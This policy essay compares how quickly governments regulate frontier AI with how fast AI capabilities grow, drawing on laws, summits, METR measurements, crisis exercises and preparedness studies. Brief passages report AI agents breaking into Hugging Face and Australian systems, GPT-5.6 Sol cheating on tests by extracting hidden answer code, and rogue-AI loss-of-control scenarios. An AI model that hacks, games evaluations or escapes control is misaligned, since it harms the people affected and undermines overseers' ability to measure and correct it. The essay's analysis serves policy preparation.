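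California's law has one advantage over Europe's. Large developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, before any release. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model while the company was still using it only for research. But the summaries are confidential, and the company writes them. Loss of control is also a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify too. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not always have to be reported.

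### What a state cannot do

Neither state can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model under these laws. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's annual revenue is close to $70 billion, as Axios reported, the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. The European maximum on the same revenue would be about $2.1 billion.

Even a stricter state law would have other limits. States cannot control chip exports or make treaties with China, and their officials generally lack the classified intelligence that would help them judge how a hostile government might use a model. A company that trained its models elsewhere and sold nothing in California could ignore the state's rules. Congress could also preempt all of these laws with a single statute, and the Trump administration wants it to.

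State laws may help the federal government respond more quickly. Congress can copy duties that companies have already learned to carry out, and it can see which ones produced useful information. American states have often tested nuclear and environmental rules before they were adopted nationally. But a developer facing several different state laws has a strong reason to ask Congress for one weaker federal law.

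### Canada, Australia and South Korea

Canada started almost as early as the EU. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act originally concerned "high-impact" uses of AI. Like the EU, Canada had begun before the danger was plain and had to rewrite its bill. In November 2023, while the EU was making a similar change, the Canadian government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, ending the session. The bill lapsed because Canadian bills do not survive the end of a session, whereas a European proposal can continue after an election.

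In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and general-purpose models, but its national AI plan of December 2025 dropped them in favour of existing laws and a new safety institute. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached Australian government defences. The government said no personal medical records were known to have been accessed, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

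The guardrails would probably not have stopped the breach, because they would have applied to AI developers and users in Australia, and OpenAI was training and testing its agents elsewhere. Better defences would have helped more. Narayan cited the incident to argue for stronger British defences, saying that a similar breach in Britain seemed "likely, if not inevitable". An AI incident in one democracy may therefore serve as a warning to another.

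South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. On paper, that puts South Korea ahead of Britain, Canada and Australia. But much of the act is about promoting the Korean AI industry, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it fined anyone.

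### What the summits promised

Britain began the series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious harm through misuse or loss of control and that understanding these risks was urgent. The declaration did not commit them to any rules. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do to avoid them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

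The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from the subject. Its declaration was mostly about inclusion and sustainability, and the American and British governments refused to sign it. The fourth summit, in India in February 2026, concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI. A government that had taken the Bletchley warning seriously would have got less help from each later summit, even though the technology was advancing.

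The early summits still had some effect. Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives officials a shared account of the evidence. In Seoul, companies promised frameworks that one to two years later became the basis of legal duties in the European code of practice and in SB 53. A voluntary commitment can lead to a law by establishing what companies can reasonably do.

Burnham hopes to revive the Bletchley approach when Britain leads the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. He wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which people can always intervene in AI systems, developers report incidents and independent experts check how they manage risks. The summit is due on 27–28 November (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), fourteen months after Hinton told Congress it had "maybe a year".

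The G20 works by consensus, so the United States would have to agree to any compact, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A compact that both Trump and Xi Jinping could sign might be no stronger than the Bletchley declaration. The Commons committee on business and science had this risk in mind when it said the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

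The United States and China have also started to talk directly about AI. Axios and Reuters reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government agreed to limit what its developers build or to let the other inspect them.

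A channel for incidents could still be valuable in the first hours of a crisis. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Chatham House found that the world learned little from COVID-19 partly because governments disputed its origin, and a working channel would make a similar dispute less likely. The one earlier agreement of substance came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was easy to make because neither side wanted to do otherwise.

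### What China has regulated quickly

China is often quicker than any democracy to regulate AI. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final rules took effect that August. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect two years later. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some humanlike agents before then.

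These rules mostly address different dangers. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The chatbot rules address emotional dependence, children and users at risk of suicide, which worry democracies too. Officials didn't need to believe in superintelligence to adopt any of these rules. The Communist Party already had a large system for controlling online speech, and it extended it to AI-generated text.

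The Chinese government has recognised the larger danger in non-binding documents. A safety framework published under its direction in September 2025 discusses the possibility of people losing control of AI. Xi has said that AI will "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). The article also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who replied to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That essay also called for keeping China behind in AI, so the reply does not show what Chinese officials think about the technical risk.

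China's speed is weak evidence that an autocracy would respond sooner to transformative AI. China can impose rules in months because the party does not need a legislature's consent, and it could presumably use the same methods against a dangerous model if its leaders became convinced of the danger. But its generative AI rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese laboratory that used an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act similarly would not cover an American laboratory that did this.

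## How long lawmaking takes compared with how fast AI changes

A government responds in time if it recognizes a danger, decides what to do and acts on the decision before the danger arrives. Researchers have measured how long governments take to pass laws and carry them out. They know less about how long recognition takes, because it is rarely clear when officials began to believe a warning. The time left to respond to AI is the least certain, with forecasts of AGI or automated AI research ranging from about two years to more than twenty.

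### Ordinary laws

The European Parliament's review of its 2014–2019 term found that 89% of laws passed at first reading, on average about 18 months after the Commission proposed them. The AI Act took about twice as long. In the United States, unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so counting from the introduction of the bill that passed understates how long a law took if earlier versions failed. Sponsors first introduced the Brady bill, which required background checks on gun buyers, in 1987, and it became law in 1993.

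Carrying out a law can take longer than passing it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 regulations and found that agencies took about four years on average to write them, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The office chose these regulations as case studies, so the average may not hold for others. Its 2012 review of workplace safety standards found a longer average of more than seven years.

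The American banking reforms after the 2008 crash show delays in proposing a law, passing it, and writing the rules to carry it out. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the government published its reform plan nine months later. Congress took another 13 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. Five years after that, agencies had finished only about two-thirds of the roughly 390 rules the act required, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

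Even specialists with access to a company's private data can be slow to recognize that its AI models may have crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* of 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Nearly four months had passed by then, and a legislator without METR's access would have had little chance of noticing sooner.

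### Laws passed within weeks

Congress has moved far faster in emergencies.

| Law | Event that prompted it | Signed | Interval | First effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Police and intelligence agencies get many new powers at once |
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 days | The Treasury buys shares in large banks in late October |
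| CARES Act | President declares a COVID-19 emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 days | Households begin receiving payments in mid-April |

In each case the damage had already begun, and hardly anyone disputed it. Congress mostly gave money or powers to existing agencies, and officials had already done some of the work. The Justice Department had wanted several of the Patriot Act's powers for years, and Treasury staff had written a bank rescue plan called "Break the Glass" in April 2008.

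Investors also pressed Congress to act in 2008. When the House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September, the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day, and four days later the House passed a revised bill. With AI, investors would probably press Congress not to act, since shares could fall because Congress was about to restrain developers.

These intervals are short partly because they are measured from the disaster. In September 1999, a federal commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that Americans would probably die in attacks on their own soil. The Patriot Act became law 25 months after that warning.

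An AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals across the country would resemble these emergencies, and Congress might well approve money for repairs within weeks. A law to limit the next generation of models would have fewer of these advantages, because the worst harm would still be in the future, some developers would resist, and CAISI is far smaller than the Treasury and cannot give companies orders.

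Emergency laws can also do lasting harm. The National Security Agency later relied on the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not authorise this.

### How METR measures the pace of AI

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, often by paying people to try it. It then fits a curve to an agent's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

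METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish sooner than people, or that it can do any two-hour job. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's human testers are also new to the tasks, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

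The original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a wider range of one doubling every three to twelve months. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older set had given 109 days since 2024, so much of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR chooses and which models it tests.

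The faster pace showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that METR's latest update put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were devoting much of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error.

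### Why the newest values are uncertain

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. In January 2026 its collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, but the plausible range was from under three hours to about twelve. By May METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

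When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

*How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. That is a fair defence of the general trend, but it does not make the estimate for the latest models more precise.

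The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore complete a week of well-defined programming and still have poor judgement about what research is worth doing.

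Results from real work are also less impressive. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those taking four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That implies a time horizon of only a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the overestimate is growing.

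Naam's evidence is stronger on how long a task AI agents can complete than on how fast that length is growing. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew slowly between June and October. But in March the agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, a smaller share than they now complete of tasks twice as long. At that lower success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in about eight months or less. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could skew both comparisons.

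### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

Suppose Congress takes a year to pass an AI statute and the main duties begin 18 months later, as in the draft SAFE AI Act. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 180-fold in those 30 months (7.5 doublings). If an executive order takes three months, the time horizon will grow about 1.7-fold in that time (0.75 doublings). The table gives the results for other doubling times.

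| Measure | Growth if doubling takes 3 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law, 45 days | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Executive order, 3 months | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Statute, 30 months | about 1,000-fold | about 180-fold | about 20-fold |

Which estimate of the doubling time is right makes little difference to how capable models will be when the executive order takes effect, but a very large difference by the time the statute does. A horizon of one 40-hour working week would grow to more than three and a half working years if it increased 180-fold, but to only about five months if it increased 20-fold.

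A horizon 180 times longer does not make AI 180 times more dangerous. A model that could finish a year-long software project might be no better at helping someone make a virus, and one with a much shorter horizon could still do great harm if it was unusually good at finding flaws in software, as Claude Mythos was. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues for 30 months, and nobody knows whether it will.

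Some laws become outdated faster than others. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power may miss dangerous ones once developers learn to train them with less. A regulator's right to inspect a laboratory would be as useful for the models of 2029 as for those of 2026. Legislators who expect to be slow can therefore write rules that don't depend on what current models can do.

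### The time left under rival forecasts

Independent forecasts disagree by more than two decades. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Senate there was an even chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports its panel's answers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

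The next table shows the chance that each milestone would arrive before a measure begun in December 2026 took effect. For simplicity, it assumes that a milestone's chance of arriving is the same every month until it arrives. The slowest measure takes 63 months, the time the EU took to go from its first AI Act proposal to enforcement powers over frontier models.

| Forecast | Time to the median date | Too late for a 3-month order | Too late for a 30-month statute | Too late for a 63-month law |
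|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated AI research | about 25 months | 8% | 56% | 83% |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 70 months | 3% | 26% | 46% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI | about 23 years | under 1% | 6% | 11% |

The same legislature would therefore probably be late if Kokotajlo is right and early if the institute's experts are. On these assumptions, a statute that takes 30 months would have about a one in four chance of arriving too late under Metaculus's forecast (the middle row), even though the median of 70 months might seem to leave plenty of time. Real forecasters probably put less weight on the next few months than the table does, which would lower the figures in the first column most.

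The three forecasts are also about different events, and none of them gives the date after which a law would no longer help. Rules against AI-assisted hacking would already come too late to prevent some attacks, but rules on how companies share the profits of AGI might still be useful years after it arrives.

None of these forecasters has a track record on AGI, because it has not happened yet. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates predictions of particular years among the least reliable signals officials have. It rates the general movement towards earlier dates as more reliable. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

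Not every forecast has moved earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gave Metaculus's date for general AI as mid-2030 in February 2025, and by July 2026 the forecast date was about two years later. But the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### If AI speeds up its own development

All of these calculations would change if AI began to do most AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines what might follow. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Better AI would act as a larger and faster research staff, which would then build even better AI.

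Progress speeds up in this loop only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues express this as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *A* is the quality of AI software, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much additional research labour helps and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Because *λ* is larger, each doubling of quality takes only about 76% as long as the one before.

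If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and progress keeps accelerating, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a steady pace. By the end of those 17 months, AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. If a law passed on the day AI research became fully automatic but its main duties began 18 months later, all nine doublings would happen before those duties applied.

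The estimate has serious weaknesses. For two of the three research areas, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that last three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They think AI's contribution was approaching the level needed to start the loop but had not yet reached it.

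Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence of a partial speed-up. After an 11-week investigation inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with low confidence. If the estimated rate is right, Anthropic now makes nearly as much progress during a one-year delay in Congress as it used to make during a two-year delay.

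The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that human researchers were still in charge and used AI mostly as an assistant. But Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. He also noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers.

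Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They would start by requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, which would help governments recognize what is happening sooner.

### Whether it is safer to prepare too early

Sarma and colleagues examine a common argument for preparing as if AGI is near, which is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, they may face dangerous systems without safeguards and have to improvise rules. If it does not arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for skilled staff and testing laboratories, which would be useful anyway.

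The RAND report, which language models mostly drafted and people revised, also gives the case against regulating early. Premature rules can burden small companies more than large ones, discourage open-weight models and hinder defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted because of a rule. Taken to extremes, the argument for early rules could justify almost any precaution, since one can always point to a possible catastrophe.

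The forecasts help show how large the asymmetry is. Suppose again, using the earlier formula for deciding whether to wait, that the danger has a one in ten chance of being real and that a year's wait would settle the question. Under Kokotajlo's forecast and the table's assumptions, the delay has about a 28% chance of making the precaution useless, so acting now is worthwhile if the loss would be more than about 33 times the cost of the precaution. The threshold is about 81 times under Metaculus's forecast and roughly 390 times under the expert panel's.

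If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a precaution would be worth up to about $300 billion on the shortest of these timelines and about $26 billion on the longest. Testing laboratories and incident reports would cost far less than either sum, so they would be justified under all three forecasts. A long halt to frontier development might cost more than either, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on the timeline and the likelihood of the danger. Sarma and colleagues accept the asymmetry only for security, where they think officials should assume the shorter plausible timelines and build the capacity to test models before release.

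In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht doubts that anyone can write good rules for superintelligence yet. He thinks detailed proposals are bound to miss the point until people have seen AGI at work, and would rather strengthen governments' ability to understand AI and cope with lost jobs. He also warns that a shock that finally made legislators act might come too late for the state to do much. But his advice assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and he says it does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion.

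### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, so governments can watch for harm and correct their rules along the way. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people use it for. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

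This is a good reason to doubt that AI with a time horizon of a year would put most office workers out of work a year later. It is also consistent with the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's real work. If the danger comes from how widely people use AI, a statute that takes 30 months could easily be in time.

Some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital that has never bought any AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research before anyone outside has seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that attackers face practical obstacles too and that defenders can use the same tools. This reply is strongest in computing, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw as quickly as an attacker finds it. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself,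 whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Sarma and colleagues would time each policy according to the danger it addresses. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, while help for displaced workers can wait until there are signs of job losses. But the government would need to prepare these programmes in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

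## Crisis exercises and the state of government preparation

To prepare for an AI crisis, officials must know what they would need in one. Some researchers have tried to find out by running simulated crises with officials. Others have listed what a response would require and assessed how much of it a government could provide.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis. A facilitator tells them what has happened, and they agree on a response. The facilitator may then describe how the situation has changed. Note-takers record the arguments and decisions. Organisers often repeat the exercise with new groups to see which problems recur.

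RAND devised its "Day After" method in the 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Players dealt with a crisis set some years in the future, then returned to the present and discussed how the government should prepare for it. In the AGI version, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security.

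RAND publishes the results of its crisis exercises in a series called *Infinite Potential*. Each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign that the world may be heading towards transformative AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). One person plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

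### The main exercises

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) four times ran RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack across the world. Players had to work out what the attack meant for American security, then recommend a response to the president. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and a pandemic follows.

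RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior European officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, the players learned of an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards. In the first half they could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would not stop criminals from using a rival model that anyone could download.

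The game Intelligence Rising covers a decade of AI development. Teams pursue conflicting aims, according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that races to build AI were destabilising. They thought international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

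Kokotajlo's group held about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 story of how superintelligence might arrive. The group has since turned the story into a game in which one player speaks for the AI systems. These exercises help people think through the story's consequences, but they cannot confirm its dates because the players start from its assumptions.

Governments have organised exercises too. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency brought together more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies to practise responding to an AI security incident, and later published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start work immediately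 on the most difficult scenarios, though it called its findings preliminary.

### Problems that recur

In several of these scenarios, players must act before they know what caused the crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the president might threaten retaliation if Chinese hackers had launched the attack, but if rogue agents had launched it, he might need Beijing's help to shut down the computers they were running on. Wrongly blaming China could start a conflict with the country whose help he needed. The same uncertainty arose in July 2026, when several days passed between the first news of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible.

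Players also have to decide who is in charge. In all three European sessions, officials discussed when a wave of AI-assisted attacks stops being a routine problem, which one agency usually handles, and becomes a national crisis, which goes to the cabinet. Until someone decides, the agency and the cabinet may each wait for the other to act.

Rivalry is the main problem in Intelligence Rising. A team that pauses to make its system safer gives the others time to catch up, so each team has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Amodei made much the same argument for coordinated pacing in September 2026.

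An exercise can reveal problems that a government doesn't fix before a real crisis. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and warned of shortages of medical supplies. COVID-19 appeared about two months later, and both problems hampered the American response.

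### What games cannot show

Players in RAND's exercises know beforehand that there will be a crisis, and the game begins with the president's most senior advisers already gathered to discuss it. The game therefore skips most of the recognition stage, which in reality can take the longest, as it did after Einstein's letter. It also ends when the players make their recommendation, before any agency has to carry it out. The exercises therefore test mainly the decision stage, and two hours of play can't show how long a real decision would take.

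Designers also influence the result through the facts and options they provide. In 2002 the American armed forces held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who commanded the opposing side, sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. AI exercises could go wrong in the same way if the organisers rule out a move they hadn't expected.

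The findings about racing need similar caution because Intelligence Rising gives teams conflicting aims, so some of the racing comes from the rules. The published lessons also rely on the judgement of three senior facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The finding is plausible because real companies do compete, but the 43 games had similar rules and so are not independent pieces of evidence.

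Exercises are therefore better at revealing gaps, such as a power that nobody has, than at predicting what leaders would do.

### The government's testers and the companies they test

In a real crisis, governments would turn to their testing bodies to find out what an AI system could do. The table compares the American and British bodies.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $10 million | About £66 million (nearly $90 million) |
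| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary, and has included Claude Mythos and Fable |
| Legal right to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The budgets are approximate and come from different years. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and the British figure is from 2025, when UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The gap seems to have lasted, as *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reported in April that the British institute received roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI. The £500 million that Burnham has since announced should increase British capacity, but it also has to pay for cyber defences.

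If OpenAI's revenue is close to $70 billion a year, the company takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in about 75 minutes and UK AISI's in about 11 hours. A tester doesn't need to spend as much as a developer, but it does need people who understand the newest systems. Winter and Bullock point out that companies sometimes pay such people tens or hundreds of times a government salary. British ministers have made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of UK AISI's official performance targets.

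Access may matter more than money. METR is a small organisation, but it was able to estimate how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research because the company let it investigate from the inside. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI could require such an investigation. A developer could also withdraw its cooperation when officials most needed it, for example after an accident that exposed the company to lawsuits.

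### What a response would need

On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups met at the US Capitol to discuss how prepared the country was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panellists thought the government lacked the capacity to respond effectively to more general and autonomous AI. They described its efforts as fragmented and aimed mostly at current systems. The government had spent heavily on developing and using AI but had no robust plans for a future system that caused widespread harm.

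Many participants favoured "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whether AGI was near or far off. One option was a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created in 2004 after its agencies failed to share what they knew before the September 11 attacks. The new centre would combine intelligence with emergency planning and leave AI development to others. The Super Intelligence Force could become a similar centre, though its main task so far is to write a report.

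Participants in the meeting gave informed opinions but did not inspect any agency. The Future of Life Institute co-organised and paid for the meeting, and the institute's campaign against superintelligence may have influenced the agenda. But two of the legislators who attended, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, have since pressed for Congress to organise itself better on AI.

A more systematic attempt followed in August 2026, when Mengesha, Collins and colleagues published *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Most governments rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst ones. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Flu was Britain's top-ranked risk from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as often happened with COVID-19. Mengesha and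 colleagues would instead list many possible crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each.

They chose four dangers: loss of control over AI, and AI-assisted seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether people approved the AI's actions, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. This forced them to include crises they might not have thought of. Lists of emergencies can otherwise be too narrow, as in an older American list where 12 of the 15 involved terrorism.

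They defined a capability as an action and its target, such as containing an AI system already in use, cutting off computing power, verifying what a developer reports, or organising joint action with other countries. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and what harm it might do.

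They concluded that, of the 13 capabilities they rated, a government would generally have to prepare 12 in advance. The gap between what a response needed and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. That pattern makes sense because governments already have health agencies and cyber defence centres, but few have anyone whose job is to stop a runaway AI system.

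Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 12 work is 28%. If each works 99% of the time, the chance is 89%. On these ratings, a government good at most parts of a response could still fail because it neglected one.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But mobilising institutions could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis is sensible and takes few resources, but someone must also be able to switch off the AI system involved.

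These numbers are illustrative. Mengesha and colleagues identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, and at most two people rated each one. They rated a generic competent government, so the results do not show how well Britain or the United States would do. The method is more valuable than the percentages, because officials could repeat it with more experts and their own agencies' records.

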